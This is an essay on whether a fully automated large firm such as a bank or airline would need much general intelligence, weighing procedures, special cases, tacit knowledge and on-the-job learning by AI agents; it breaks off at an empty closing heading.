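# How much general intelligence would a fully automated large firm need?

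## What it means for a firm to need intelligence

Large companies do most of their work by procedure. A procedure is a fixed set of steps for handling a kind of case, and it may be written in a staff manual or in software. An airline, for example, has procedures for selling a seat, checking a bag and rostering a crew. People write these procedures, and both people and computers carry them out. People also deal with special cases, which are cases that no existing procedure handles correctly.

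In an essay published in early 2026, Metacritic Capital considered full automation, in which AI and other machines do all of a firm's work, including management. It argued that a fully automated J.P. Morgan Chase (the largest American bank) or Southwest Airlines would have little need for intelligence. In its account, a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, would write the firm's procedures and then wait in the background for special cases. Whether this is right depends partly on facts about airlines and banks, and partly on what "intelligence" and "need" mean.

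### A refund request

An airline might refund passengers who cancel within a day of booking and passengers whose flight it cancels or delays by more than three hours. Everyone else would get a travel credit. Software can apply this rule to thousands of requests an hour because it only has to look up the booking time and the flight record.

A youth orchestra asks an airline for a refund. It bought forty seats for its players and six for its cellos, but a week before departure the airline switched to an aircraft whose seats cannot hold a cello. The software finds no cancellation or delay, so it offers a travel credit. The credit is useless to an orchestra with a concert to play, but nothing in the booking record shows this.

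When the orchestra's manager calls the airline, the response depends on how much authority the person who answers has. According to the textbook chapter *Organizational Structure*, many airlines restrict junior staff to a limited list of acceptable responses, while a few, including Southwest, trust them to deal with complaints. At a strict airline, the call goes to a supervisor and perhaps then to a customer relations manager. That manager understands that the players' seats are worthless without seats for the cellos, looks for another flight on the old type of aircraft, finds none and authorises the refund.

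Over the following months, a harpist and then a courier with a crated painting make similar complaints. An analyst proposes adding to the rule that if a change of aircraft makes an extra seat unusable for the item declared at booking, the whole party can get a refund. The analyst has to find out whether the booking system records the item at all, whether passengers would start declaring cellos they don't have to get out of non-refundable fares, and what the change would cost. Once programmers have built it in, the next orchestra gets its refund in seconds without anyone at the airline having to consider the case.

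The firm needed intelligence here to write the procedure, to run it, and to handle the case it got wrong. Design-time intelligence is the capability a firm uses to write or revise a procedure. Run-time intelligence is the capability it uses each time it handles a case. An ordinary refund takes almost no run-time intelligence, but the orchestra's request, which also arrived at run time, took about as much understanding as rewriting the procedure did. The 2026 claim is therefore about proportions. It allows for a great deal of intelligence at design time and some at run time, as long as the firm seldom needs either.

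A little arithmetic makes the proportions easier to see. Let D be the cost of writing a procedure and N the number of cases it handles before someone has to rewrite it. Let r be the cost of running it on an ordinary case, s the share of cases that are special, and h the cost of handling one special case. The average cost of thinking, per case, is then

D/N + (1 − s) × r + s × h

Suppose, with invented figures, that the procedure costs $10,000 to write and lasts for a million cases, that an ordinary case costs one cent, and that one case in a thousand is special and costs $20. The average cost per case is then about four cents, half of it from special cases. The average rises above a dollar if one case in twenty is special, or if special cases stay rare but the procedure wears out after ten thousand cases. The essay's picture holds only if N is large and s is small, and the fact that firms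 run on procedures doesn't establish either condition.

### Programmed and nonprogrammed decisions

In 1960 Herbert Simon, a scholar of administration who helped found the field of AI, placed decisions on a continuum from programmed to nonprogrammed. *A Framework for Management Information Systems* (Gorry and Morton, 1971) gives his definitions in full. A decision is programmed to the extent that it is routine and someone has worked out a definite procedure for it, so that nobody has to treat it afresh each time. It is nonprogrammed to the extent that it is novel, unstructured and consequential. The organisation then has no specific procedure to follow and has to rely on its "general capacity" for acting intelligently and adapting to the problem.

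He said a decision might lack a procedure because the problem is new, because its structure is hard to make out, or because it matters so much that it deserves to be handled individually. A bank could write a rule for deciding whether to buy a rival, for example, but its directors would still want to think the purchase through because of its importance.

Simon also split any decision into three phases: noticing that something calls for a decision, working out possible courses of action, and choosing among them. Gorry and Morton call a problem fully structured only when rules can handle all three. Their example is a simple stockroom, where a falling stock level triggers an order and a formula sets the quantity. The refund software fails at the first phase of the orchestra's request because it has no step for noticing that the standard answer is absurd. Once somebody has noticed, the remedy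 is fairly obvious. An automated firm therefore needs a way to recognize special cases as well as something clever to handle them.

Refunds are also among a firm's lower-level decisions. Gorry and Morton use a scale from Robert Anthony, a writer on management control. It runs from operational control (seeing that specific tasks get done) up to strategic planning (choosing the firm's objectives and the resources to pursue them). An airline that had automated every refund would still have to make strategic decisions, such as which aircraft to order. These decisions come up irregularly, rely on predictions about the outside world, and involve a few senior people working in what Gorry and Morton describe as a nonrepetitive and often creative way.

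In a working company, difficult cases move up the hierarchy and procedures move down. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, describes how a fast, standardised production system works well only while its inputs stay within narrow limits, so firms surround it with adaptable people who handle whatever does not fit. Klahr and Leavitt, in *Tasks, Organization Structures, and Computer Programs*, an essay from the mid-1960s, observed that new tasks often enter an organisation at the top in a vague form. Senior people define them and hand them to the level below, which defines them further, until they are routine enough for a specialised department or a computer. By then, senior people have presumably moved on to other vague problems.

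Langlois distinguishes parametric from structural variation. Parametric variation is variety within a known set of possibilities, and machines can handle it cheaply. Structural variation is anything outside that set. The orchestra was structural variation until the analyst added a line to the rule, which made it parametric. The disagreement between the essay and the critics is largely about whether a firm would ever run out of structural variation. Klahr and Leavitt wrote as though new cases would keep arising.

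In a 1960 essay that Langlois quotes, Simon also predicted that machines would be technically able to replace people in "any and all human functions in organizations" in "much less than twenty-five years". Elsewhere that year he said twenty years. Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of old AI forecasts, found this second passage more modest than its reputation. In it, Simon expected people to keep the jobs in which machines had the smallest advantage, including some nonprogrammed problem solving and some face-to-face service. They would do less of the daily work and become "somewhat more involved in maintaining the system that performs the work". The 2026 picture is similar, except that the superintelligence has the role Simon gave to people.

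Simon's forecast had the wrong dates. A few years later, Klahr and Leavitt looked at companies and found that computers had taken over many routine jobs at the lower levels but had barely touched those of top managers. Four decades after the forecast, Langlois thought it was debatable at best whether any computer had duplicated human problem solving, but he judged that Simon's account of who would do what had held up remarkably well.

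A missed date tells us about the machines of the time and little about how much intelligence a company needs. Rader (1968), a General Electric executive, addressed that question more directly in a reply titled *Will Management Be Automated By 1975*. Rader's answer was yes if automation meant systems planning, new machines or faster responses to customers, but never if it meant making all decisions in advance. No improvement in computers would answer that objection, because it concerns what anyone can know beforehand. The 2026 essay partly concedes the point by keeping a superintelligence on call, and the concession is larger the more often the firm has to consult it.

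### Breadth and depth

"Little intelligence" could mean little breadth or little depth. Breadth is how many kinds of task a system can do competently. Depth is how hard a problem it can solve within one kind of task.

Chess takes depth and almost no breadth. The programs that eventually beat the world champion could not have answered a customer's letter. According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, some of the first AI researchers had believed that whoever got to the essence of great chess would have reached the core of human intellect. An airline's nearest equivalent to chess is crew rostering. Every month the planner must solve the same kind of very hard mathematical problem, fitting thousands of pilots and cabin staff to flights without breaking the rules on rest.

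An office assistant's work, by contrast, is varied but not difficult. In a week, the assistant might move a meeting, chase an invoice, find out why a visitor's badge does not work and rewrite a paragraph for someone who is annoyed. In *I Think AGI Just Happened*, Miessler (2026) estimates that even the most basic office job involves dozens or hundreds of such small tasks in a day or week, and argues that this is why these jobs require generality. General intelligence here means breadth at human level or above, including the ability to cope with unfamiliar tasks.

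The orchestra's request needed so little depth that any sensible adult could have settled it. But settling it required knowing roughly how big a cello is, what an orchestra is for, how fares work and how the airline would look in a newspaper if it refused. A firm full of such cases would need a good deal of general intelligence but little brilliance, so showing that corporate work is easy doesn't show that a narrow machine could do it.

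### Two meanings of "need"

In the strict sense, a firm needs a capability if it would stop functioning without it. By that standard, the airline does not need anyone who understands cellos, because it can refuse every orchestra that asks and keep flying. Many companies have handled odd complaints badly for years and survived. Mishandling a grounded fleet or a sudden cash shortage would do more harm. The minimum capability the firm needs therefore depends on the hardest problem it must get right to keep functioning, however rarely that problem comes up.

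In the looser, more commercial sense, a firm needs whatever capability is worth paying for. This idea is also old. *What have computers to do with management?* (1959), a short paper from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, held that once programmers had solved the technical problems, the choice between a person and a computer would depend less on feasibility than on the economic and other consequences.

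Refunds illustrate the commercial sense of needing intelligence. Because nothing marks the orchestra's request as special, the airline can catch it only by having something capable read every request. Suppose that catching one such mistake saves $2,000 of business, and that having a capable AI model read a request costs 50 cents. If one request in a thousand is of this kind, each reading brings in $2 on average, which more than covers its cost. If only one in ten thousand is, each reading brings in 20 cents and loses money, unless the price falls to, say, five cents. These figures are invented, but in general, as capable models get cheaper, the amount of intelligence worth buying rises, while the amount the firm needs to survive stays the same.

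But Simon also argued from comparative advantage, the principle that work should go to whoever is relatively best at it. If computers were a hundred times faster than executives at investment decisions and only ten times faster at handling employees' grievances, he wrote, firms would give the investments to the computers and leave the grievances to the executives. A fully automated firm has no executives, but the same reasoning can apply to dividing work between machines. The firm may do better to give ordinary refunds to a small model (a language model cheap enough to run in large numbers), even if a frontier model (one of the most capable available) would handle them slightly better. The argument weakens if frontier models become so cheap and plentiful that the firm has no better use for them.

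Langlois goes further and argues that building narrow machines will usually make economic sense, whatever AI turns out to be capable of. Adapting the surroundings to a simple machine tends to cost less than building a machine that can cope with anything. Railway companies, for example, laid track rather than build a locomotive that could climb like a mule. Similarly, the airline can stop selling seats for cellos. It would then need less intelligence but earn a little less money, and whether that is worthwhile depends on the price of intelligence.

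That price matters more than it did in 1960, because the machines now exist. AI agents are AI models that use software tools to pursue a goal over many steps. As of December 2026, they often finish programming work that would take a skilled person a day or more, and companies run them singly or in large teams. Miessler, who counts an AI system as generally intelligent once it can replace an average knowledge worker, thought in July 2026 that such a system had just arrived. Even if that was premature, we still need to know what an airline would do with one such system for every desk job, and how many of those jobs a simpler system could do.

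## The case that large firms need little intelligence

Metacritic Capital published its essay no earlier than 6 February 2026, the date of a post that the essay quotes. The author called the claim "extremely controversial" and admitted to exaggerating it to make a point, so finding one airline task that requires cleverness would do little to refute it. It is more worthwhile to test the milder underlying claim that a large firm could do nearly all its work with cheap, simple machinery and would spend little on anything more capable.

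This claim doesn't depend on AI progress slowing down. Metacritic Capital assumed that a superintelligence exists and asked how much of its intelligence a firm would use. The Daily Upside's *AGI Could Be Limitless. Will Your Enterprise Really Need it?* argues instead that the value of AI to companies follows a bell curve and that current AI is already near the top. One profitable new use for a smarter model would be evidence against that argument, but weaker evidence against Metacritic Capital's, which is about a firm that is already fully automated.

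### Software with people at the edges

The argument starts from the observation that software already runs the routine operations of large firms, and people handle the rest. When someone pays for groceries with a bank card, software checks the balance, looks for signs of fraud, moves the money and records the payment without involving a bank employee. Employees step in when a customer wants to talk to someone, a payment looks suspicious, or the software has to change.

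This arrangement is decades old. According to Stratechery's *Enterprise Philosophy and the First Wave of AI*, companies first used computers mainly for accounting and resource planning, which people had previously done by hand. JPMorganChase, the bank in Metacritic Capital's example, now describes itself much as the essay does, having told shareholders that it was as much a technology company as a bank.

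The premise is empirical, and it is plainly right as a description of transactions. *Letter to Shareholders* (Lake, 2026) reports that the bank serves 86.6 million consumers and 7.4 million small businesses. That is roughly 290 customers for each of its 320,000 or so employees, many of whom never deal with the public, so employees could not give each payment their attention.

The premise is weaker as a description of where the effort goes. The same bank has more than 5,000 branches, and 320,000 people is a large number to describe as working at the edges. Some do work that software could already do, while others do the work that makes customers choose this bank over another. They look marginal in a count of transactions but central in a count of salaries, and neither count measures how much thinking they do.

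Metacritic Capital then treated knowledge work as whatever firms have not yet turned into software. This is closer to a definition than a finding, and the word "yet" implies a prediction that software will eventually do this work. The definition covers both a clerk who copies figures from emailed invoices into a ledger because nobody has connected the two systems, and a banker who spends two years persuading a family to sell its company. The prediction clearly fits the clerk's work, but it is much less clear that it fits the banker's.

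### A hundred times more software

Metacritic Capital expected AI to write perhaps 100 times more software than exists now, and this software to handle the special cases that people deal with today. The economic case for this is stronger than it may look.

Firms leave many special cases to people because programming is expensive. In the refund example, which uses invented figures, a procedure costs $10,000 to write and a person costs $20 to handle one special case. Ignoring the small cost of running the software, a procedure for one kind of special case pays for itself only if that kind comes up at least 500 times. An airline that sees three stranded harps a year therefore won't write one for harps. If AI cuts the cost of writing the procedure to $100, it pays for itself after five cases, which the airline would see within two years, so the airline would add a rule for harps.

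A firm could have an enormous variety of special cases and still automate most of them, provided that they recur. Many of the cases that make business seem too messy for rules may simply have been too rare to justify a programmer's time.

Cheaper programming helps much less with cases that never recur. Writing a procedure for a case that happens once takes the same thinking a person would have done to work out the right answer, and the firm then has no further use for the procedure. How far the hundredfold increase in software would reduce the need for intelligence depends on how many of a firm's special cases are repeats, which is an empirical question.

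The new software would also create some special cases. A rule for cellos and a rule for group bookings may each work well alone but together refund an orchestra twice. A firm with 100 rules has 4,950 pairs that could conflict, and a firm with 10,000 rules has about 50 million. Most of those pairs will never apply to the same case, and AI can test for conflicts far faster than people can. But somebody or something has to decide the right outcome when two rules conflict.

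### Who keeps the gains

Metacritic Capital doubted that a cleverer firm would earn much more, even if one were possible. On this view, the economy is already well organised, so few large improvements are left to find. Rivals will also have the same models, so competition will pass most of the gains on to customers.

In his classic paper *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek described how an economy can be well organised without anyone in it understanding the whole. In his example, tin becomes scarce. The firms that use tin don't have to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal. They see a higher price and use less. Tens of thousands of people adjust correctly, though perhaps only a handful know why. If prices can coordinate firms this well, an individual firm can operate with rather little knowledge of the world.

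Hayek still thought that managers mattered. In the same article he noted that firms with the same technical facilities can produce at very different costs, and that an inefficient manager can easily waste the margin on which profit depends. An economy may therefore be well organised overall and still contain many badly run firms. The essay's premise holds only if there are few such firms, which is also an empirical question.

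For example, suppose every airline sells a ticket for $200 and spends $190 to provide the flight. If only one airline uses AI to save $20 per ticket, it can triple its profit from $10 to $30. If all of them save $20, each has a reason to undercut the others, and the price falls towards $180. Profit then returns to $10, and passengers save $20.

Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, similarly told investors not to expect AI to raise profit margins much, because other companies were adopting it too, according to *JPMorgan Chase a révélé que l'IA avait permis à la banque*, an article on the French site Developpez.com. He also expected AI to make banking better and tougher (PYMNTS, *Dimon Says AI Will Make Banking Better and Tougher*, 2026).

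His chief operating officer has sounded more hopeful about the bank's own position. In *Letter to Shareholders*, Piepszak (2026) expected scale, a trusted brand and close client relationships to extend the bank's advantage as technology changes. SiliconANGLE's *Why Jamie Dimon is Sam Altman's biggest competitor* (2024) had earlier argued that the greatest value from AI would come from the data and managerial know-how held by firms like J.P. Morgan, which a rival cannot get by renting the same model. If this is right, firms with the same models will not be equal, and some of the gains will stay with those that have the best records and the most loyal clients. A chief operating officer writing to shareholders has an incentive to take this view, but so far neither side has much evidence.

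The financial results so far also give little support to Metacritic Capital's argument. Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the chief economist of Apollo Global, an American asset manager, concluded that AI had brought "zero financial payoff" to American companies outside the technology industry. If competition were passing the gains on to customers, we would expect flat profits, but we would also expect productivity to rise, since firms would be producing the same things with less. The economist saw no sign of that. The simpler explanation is that most of the gains outside technology had not yet arrived.

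A deeper problem is that this premise supports the claim that intelligence won't make firms rich, but not the claim that they will use little of it. If one of the airlines in the earlier example declines to buy the AI that saves its rivals $20 a ticket, its costs are still $190 while the market price is now $180, so it loses $10 on every passenger. The AI brought the other airlines no lasting profit, yet none of them can do without it. Competition that passes the gains to customers also forces each firm to use about as much intelligence as its rivals do.

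### The forecast

From these premises, Metacritic Capital predicted a rather undramatic future. Firms would employ fewer office workers, compete more fiercely and charge lower prices, and more people would work in personal services. An airline would change only modestly even after a century of progress.

The prediction about airlines assumes that they will keep selling roughly what they sell now. Better procedures can make a flight cheaper and more punctual, but they cannot make the aircraft much faster or move the airport closer to town. If a century of progress included a better way to travel, we could infer little from the modest change in airlines about how much intelligence had gone into transport.

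Only the prediction about offices can be tested yet, and the evidence from J.P. Morgan is mixed. In January 2026 Dimon forecast that the bank would soon need fewer employees, according to The News' *Why AI won't wipe out white-collar jobs* (2026). In June he expected to hire more AI specialists and fewer bankers, as Herrera (2026) reported in *JPMorgan poaches Nomura's international AI strategy chief*. By July the bank was crediting AI with staff reductions of up to 40%, according to the Developpez.com article, presumably in particular teams. That month Dimon said that the bank was retraining people and moving them to other jobs rather than cutting its total headcount, as Revell (2026) reported in *Dimon urges calm over fear about AI's impact on jobs*.

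These statements can all be true, because a bank can shrink one team by 40% and find other work for the people who leave it. Whether total headcount eventually falls depends on how long the bank keeps finding other work, and we can't learn that from a few months of remarks by one executive.

### Intelligence stored in software

Even if all the essay's premises about how firms run today are correct, they imply only that a large firm uses little intelligence on an ordinary case, not that its work needed little. The software works as well as it does only because it stores the intelligence of people who once thought hard about fares, fraud and cash.

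The AI researcher François Chollet drew the same distinction for chess in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have used general intelligence to learn it. A chess program can instead owe its skill to the intelligence of its creators. Chollet thought that people who credit the program with that intelligence are confusing a process with its result. Someone who concludes from a simple refund system that refunds never took much thought is making a similar mistake in the other direction.

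Storing intelligence is still very useful, and Metacritic Capital could fairly reply that this is its whole argument. Hayek quoted the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who held that civilisation advances by increasing the number of "important operations which we can perform without thinking about them". Hayek added that people constantly use rules and symbols they do not understand, and so benefit from knowledge they do not have. A new bank clerk who follows the lending manual draws on the experience of thousands of bad loans. On this view, it is a sign of success that a firm does very little thinking each day.

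The stored-intelligence objection therefore doesn't refute the essay's account of daily work, but it raises the question of how long the stored intelligence remains sufficient. Chollet argues that skill at a fixed task is enough if and only if we just want a system to handle the task as originally specified. It is not enough once the system has to deal with situations its creator did not plan for, or with changes in the task. Southwest's breakdown in December 2022, when the airline cancelled thousands of flights after a winter storm, was roughly this kind of failure.

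Hayek had rejected a view very close to the 2026 picture, that modern production needs economic decisions only at long intervals, such as when a company builds a factory, and that everything in between is more or less mechanical. He wrote that keeping costs from rising in a competitive industry takes constant struggle, and that people keep goods flowing by making new arrangements every day in response to things they did not know the day before, "by B stepping in at once when A fails to deliver".

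Hayek's evidence was the experience of businessmen, which he reported without measuring anything. It also dates from before companies had computers, and software now makes many of the adjustments he had in mind. A stockroom system can detect that supplier A is late and order from supplier B instead. Hayek gives good reason to think that firms must make decisions constantly, but those decisions can be easy.

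A better test would be to ask how long a large bank could keep operating if it stopped revising its software and manuals today. Tax rules and sanctions lists would change. Criminals would find the kinds of fraud that the bank's checks miss and commit as much of it as they could. The bank might manage for some weeks, but probably not for years.

JPMorganChase planned to spend about $19.8 billion on technology in 2026, or roughly $62,000 per employee, after decades of computerisation. This is a rough sign that the bank still has to revise its procedures, since we would expect a smaller figure if it could write them once and leave them alone. The total also includes equipment, running costs and entirely new products, so we can't tell how much of it pays for rethinking old procedures. But it does show that a firm run by software can still have a lot of software work left to do.

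### The work that is left

Metacritic Capital's argument also relies on a trend. Firms have been turning work into software for more than half a century, which gives some reason to expect them to automate the rest. But if they automated the easiest work first, their past success doesn't show whether the remaining work is slightly harder or of a different kind.

Some evidence suggests that automation did start with the easiest tasks. According to The Economist's *AI job wipe-out warnings could be wrong*, computers took over routine tasks that people could reduce to explicit rules, and seldom replaced whole jobs at once. In 1982 the economist Wassily Leontief warned that computers were starting to take on mental work, first simple and then increasingly complex. But since the early 1980s, American employment in management, professional, sales and office jobs has more than doubled, and pay in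 those jobs has risen by about a third after inflation.

The rise in office workers' pay is stronger evidence than the rise in their numbers, because a growing economy would have added office jobs anyway. If office workers had been left with only the minor tasks that programmers had not got round to automating, we would not expect firms to pay them more. Automating the routine part of office work seems to have made the rest more valuable. But that software could only follow explicit rules, and current AI is not limited in this way.

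Many economists once expected that restriction to be permanent. They thought machines could do routine tasks but not those that depend on tacit knowledge, the know-how people use at work but have not written down. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *What Will Remain for People to Do* argues that experts' attempts to draw such boundaries have proved misguided, because technology has repeatedly crossed them. This supports Metacritic Capital's position, because if nobody can name a kind of office work that will stay out of reach, it is reasonable to expect machines to do all of it eventually.

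But it matters how machines crossed those lines. Chollet quotes Friedberg, an early machine learning researcher, who in 1958 saw two ways to get a machine to practise a profession or "direct an organization". People could reduce the activity to a science so exact that they could tell the machine just what to do, or they could build a machine that managed "without being told precisely how".

The software firms have accumulated since the first corporate computers belongs to the first approach. Most of the recent progress on tacit knowledge has come from the second, in which models learn from examples and apply what they learned to each new case. The trend therefore supports the prediction that firms will automate their remaining work more than it supports the prediction that this work will take little intelligence. If an airline had a model read the orchestra's letter and arrange the refund,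 it would have automated the customer relations manager's job without turning it into a procedure.

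## The case that full automation needs broad capability

The most persuasive reply to Metacritic Capital is that ordinary corporate work has little depth but is highly varied. A machine that replaced the manager who refunded the orchestra would also have to deal with hotels that overcharged stranded passengers, colleagues who got stuck using the complaints software, and new problems that nobody had foreseen.

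AI can become very capable in one field before it is broadly capable. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recounted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that in autumn 2026 an AI system took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions in mathematics that each carry a million-dollar reward. Yet in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) said that OpenAI's GPT-6, which he credits with solving such problems, "can't be my video editor". This is one employer's judgment of one job, but many people can edit video well and hardly any could solve a Millennium problem, so how hard people find a task is a poor guide to how soon a machine will do it.

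### A medical scientist's fourteen tasks

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett made the economic version of this argument in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, published in 2025 by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. They were answering people who expect AI to automate science before everything else. These people argue that science is mostly abstract reasoning and that AI is good at abstract reasoning.

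They replied that even a scientist's job depends mainly on other abilities. A scientist has to pursue a goal without instructions for each step (agency), keep track of a project over months (long-context coherence), coordinate with colleagues, and use equipment. By the time an AI system could do all this, they argued, it could also do most other jobs, and many routine jobs would already have been automated.

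To support the claim, they took the 14 tasks that O\*NET, an American survey of occupations, lists for medical scientists. They judged that someone could do only 6 of the 14, and only one of the five most important, by abstract reasoning alone, which they defined as purely linguistic, logical or mathematical work, including writing and programming. They then had a language model, GPT-4.5, sort the tasks of 12 research occupations into those that need only abstract reasoning, those that also need complex use of a computer, and those that need someone physically present. Much of the work again needed more than abstract reasoning.

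These counts depend heavily on judgement. Erdil and Barnett called their labels guesses, and no one observed scientists at work. Three of the six tasks they classed as needing only abstract reasoning are teaching students, conferring with health departments and advising doctors, which all involve other people. If those tasks need more than reasoning, the count falls to three. Including planning and directing studies, which they ruled out but which is arguably mostly reasoning, would raise it. A language model labelled the other occupations, which made the exercise larger but not much more independent, since the model applied their categories to the same sort of short task descriptions.

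The figure is also weak evidence about a bank. Several of the tasks that failed the test involve toxic materials, tissue samples or laboratory instruments, and a loan officer handles none of these. An airline has more physical work, but most of its office staff don't do it. The part of the argument about agency, coherence and colleagues does apply to offices, but the count of 6 in 14 is only loosely relevant to it.

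Erdil and Barnett largely agree with Metacritic Capital about the depth of ability needed. Neither side thinks a bank would have much use for reasoning at the level of a Nobel laureate. Erdil and Barnett advised AI companies to work on ordinary office tasks instead, partly because the American economy spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour for research. The two sides disagree about what would replace the bank's existing staff. Metacritic Capital pictures mostly software, with a superintelligence in reserve, while Erdil and Barnett picture systems that have roughly a worker's range of abilities and run all day.

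Erdil still expects that range to take a long time. In late November 2026, after AI had proved several famous conjectures, his median date for full automation of the economy was 2040 (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

Dividing a firm's work among narrow systems would greatly reduce the number of general systems it needs, but it would still need general intelligence where work enters the firm and passes between specialists, even if the specialists themselves have none. No airline employee can both overhaul an engine and negotiate a fuel contract, and an automated airline could likewise run thousands of narrow systems that are broad only when taken together. Something still has to decide which system should get each request. A letter from an orchestra, for example, could go to refunds, group bookings or special baggage, and choosing correctly requires understanding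 the letter. Some requests will also have no narrow system to go to.

### What the manual leaves out

Even a very capable newcomer would do badly at the airline for a while, because much of what its staff know is tacit. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, argue that this explains many of the mistakes AI systems make inside companies. The company gives the AI system its procedure, but the staff also use their knowledge of the exceptions, the judgements the procedure calls for and their memory of past repairs.

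Li and Zhao give the example of a rule that customer service staff should empathise with an upset customer before discussing a solution. If a customer keeps asking how much the refund will be and the agent only sympathises, the customer becomes angrier. An experienced agent knows that the rule works for customers who want to be heard but not for those who want a figure. Li and Zhao call this decision-boundary knowledge, which means knowing where a rule stops working, which fact determines whether it applies, and who has to find that fact out.

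A company can lack this knowledge in several ways. Its manual may list procedures without recording any case in which following them went wrong. Staff may know to focus on the customer's need but still have to work out what a particular customer needs. The company may have a rule for passing complex cases to a human but no guidance on what that human should judge. After a failure, managers often add another prohibition, such as a limit on expressions of sympathy, without asking which fact the agent had misread.

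The evidence that real work depends on such knowledge is fairly old and mostly ethnographic. Julian Orr, whose study Li and Zhao cite, watched photocopier technicians diagnose faults by telling each other stories about odd machines. These stories preserved cases missing from the official documentation. Li and Zhao also cite a hospital study in which several AI tools scored well for accuracy but disappointed the hospital until managers recognised how much of the experts' know-how the tools had not captured.

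Li and Zhao's remedy is to write better rules. Each rule would state when it applies, describe a real case in which it failed, and name the fact to establish before acting. They present this as a method for others to test, so there is no measure yet of how well it works. If it works, it would move much tacit knowledge into procedures, a shift that Metacritic Capital expects.

But the method also shows why a superintelligence could not simply write the procedures in advance. The refund rule fails because the manual omits a fact about customers, and even a superintelligence could not reliably work out every such fact from the manual. Someone has to collect these facts from the people who do the work, or relearn them by making the same mistakes.

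### Working to rule

Work can slow down when staff follow written procedures to the letter, which suggests that procedures alone are not enough to run an organisation. Trade unions have often used this tactic, known as working to rule, to put pressure on employers without striking. In the summer of 1968 the Professional Air Traffic Controllers Organization, a new American union, told its members to keep aircraft exactly as far apart as the official standards required. Controllers had been letting aircraft fly closer together at busy times, and when they stopped, flights backed up around New York and other large cities.

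In 1972, British railway workers worked to rule and refused overtime. The Court of Appeal held that they were in breach of contract even though they were obeying the rule book, because they were interpreting its rules unreasonably in order to disrupt the railway. In effect, the judges found that the workers had an unwritten duty to make the rules work.

Both disputes show that the organisation had not been running on its written rules alone. They are weaker evidence that the unwritten part of the work required much intelligence. The controllers' knowledge might have fitted into a second rule about when closer spacing was acceptable. Their practice also gave up some of the safety margin for extra capacity, so departing from the official rule was not purely an improvement. And a union looks for the most disruptive reading of the rules, whereas software would apply them just as literally but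 without trying to cause delay.

The harder problem for an automated firm is finding out how work is actually done. An analyst who read the 1968 standards would have learned how far apart aircraft were supposed to be, but not how far apart they actually were. Controllers had little reason to volunteer that they were breaking a safety rule every afternoon.

### Learning on the job

People pick up this sort of knowledge by doing the work. Patel (2025) argued in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* that workers are valuable less for their raw intelligence than for their ability to build up context, examine their own failures and make small improvements as they practise. He had spent perhaps a hundred hours trying to get language models to do simple jobs for his podcast, such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. He rated the results five out of ten, which would have been acceptable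 in a new employee. But they did not improve, because whatever a model had learned about his preferences was lost when the session ended.

Patel's analogy was a saxophone lesson in which each student plays once, makes a mistake and leaves, and the teacher writes instructions for the next student, who has never touched the instrument. No student learns to play, however good the instructions become. Two Anthropic researchers had told him that even if AI progress stalled, companies could collect enough data on white-collar tasks to automate them all within five years. Patel thought that less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear in that case. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI system would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

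The saxophone may be a misleading example for office work, because playing it is a physical skill and hard to put into words. An airline's know-how includes many facts that fit into a sentence, such as that a certain hotel always overcharges or that orchestras book seats for their cellos. Patel conceded that written summaries work better in programming, where most of the material is already text. How far his argument applies to a bank depends on how much of what its staff learn can be put into words, and nobody seems to have measured this.

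AI researchers disagreed about the claim. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever agreed with Patel, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more hopeful. The AI newsletter Interconnects replied that developers would get something indistinguishable from human learning just by improving the systems around the models. They might do this partly with longer context windows, which let a model take more text into account at once. If a new employee needs six months to become useful, perhaps the record of those six months could fit in the window.

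Patel raises that possibility himself in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, but doubts that it is enough, because a model needs more memory as it keeps more information in context. The alternative is to change the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but this usually takes far more data than one workplace supplies. Cursor, a programming tool, updates a model from more than 400 million requests a day, but the model learns the same thing for everyone, which is what suggested edits programmers accept. It can't learn the habits of one accounts department that way. Patel thinks on-policy self-distillation might solve the problem by training a model to make the predictions that a copy of it makes after a long session of work.

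Two tests from 2026 suggest that agents learn from experience, but not yet reliably enough to run a department. *EdgeBench* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, 12 hours on each of 17 tasks. Runs in which the agent kept its files and feedback did better than a series of fresh starts with the same total time, so the gain came from using experience and not just from having more attempts. However, 12 hours is short compared with the time a person spends in a job.

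*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tested AI agents on longer sequences of work. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 series, each with five assignments set in one job. In one series, an engineer at a chip company reviews an old processor design, diagnoses a fault in it, repairs it, gets the repair through a security review and writes the notice to customers. The models' parameters stayed fixed, but the agents could keep notes and reusable skills. The best system passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished 23.3% of the series.

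Those figures make the agent look worse at individual assignments than it was, because a failure ended the series and every later assignment counted as failed. The best system passed 286 assignments and failed 92 that it had reached, a pass rate of about 76%. A system with that pass rate can look capable in a demonstration and still be a poor employee. If it gets each piece of work right three times in four, and each piece builds on the last, it will complete five in a row less than a quarter of the time. The exam was strict, since one missed requirement meant failure, and stronger models had appeared by December.

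Patel's forecast has changed more than the evidence on learning has. By November 2026 he expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, because he thought AI would soon automate AI research and so speed up all further progress, presumably including progress on learning. He had not concluded that current models could already learn a job.

Even slow learning would be more useful in an AI model than in a person because, as Patel noted, copies of the model could pool what they learn. When a bank clerk discovers that a certain document is often forged, thousands of other clerks still have to hear about it or discover it for themselves. Much of what employees learn now repeats what their colleagues have already learned, so a large firm run by AI copies might need only a fraction of that learning.

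### Recording what people know

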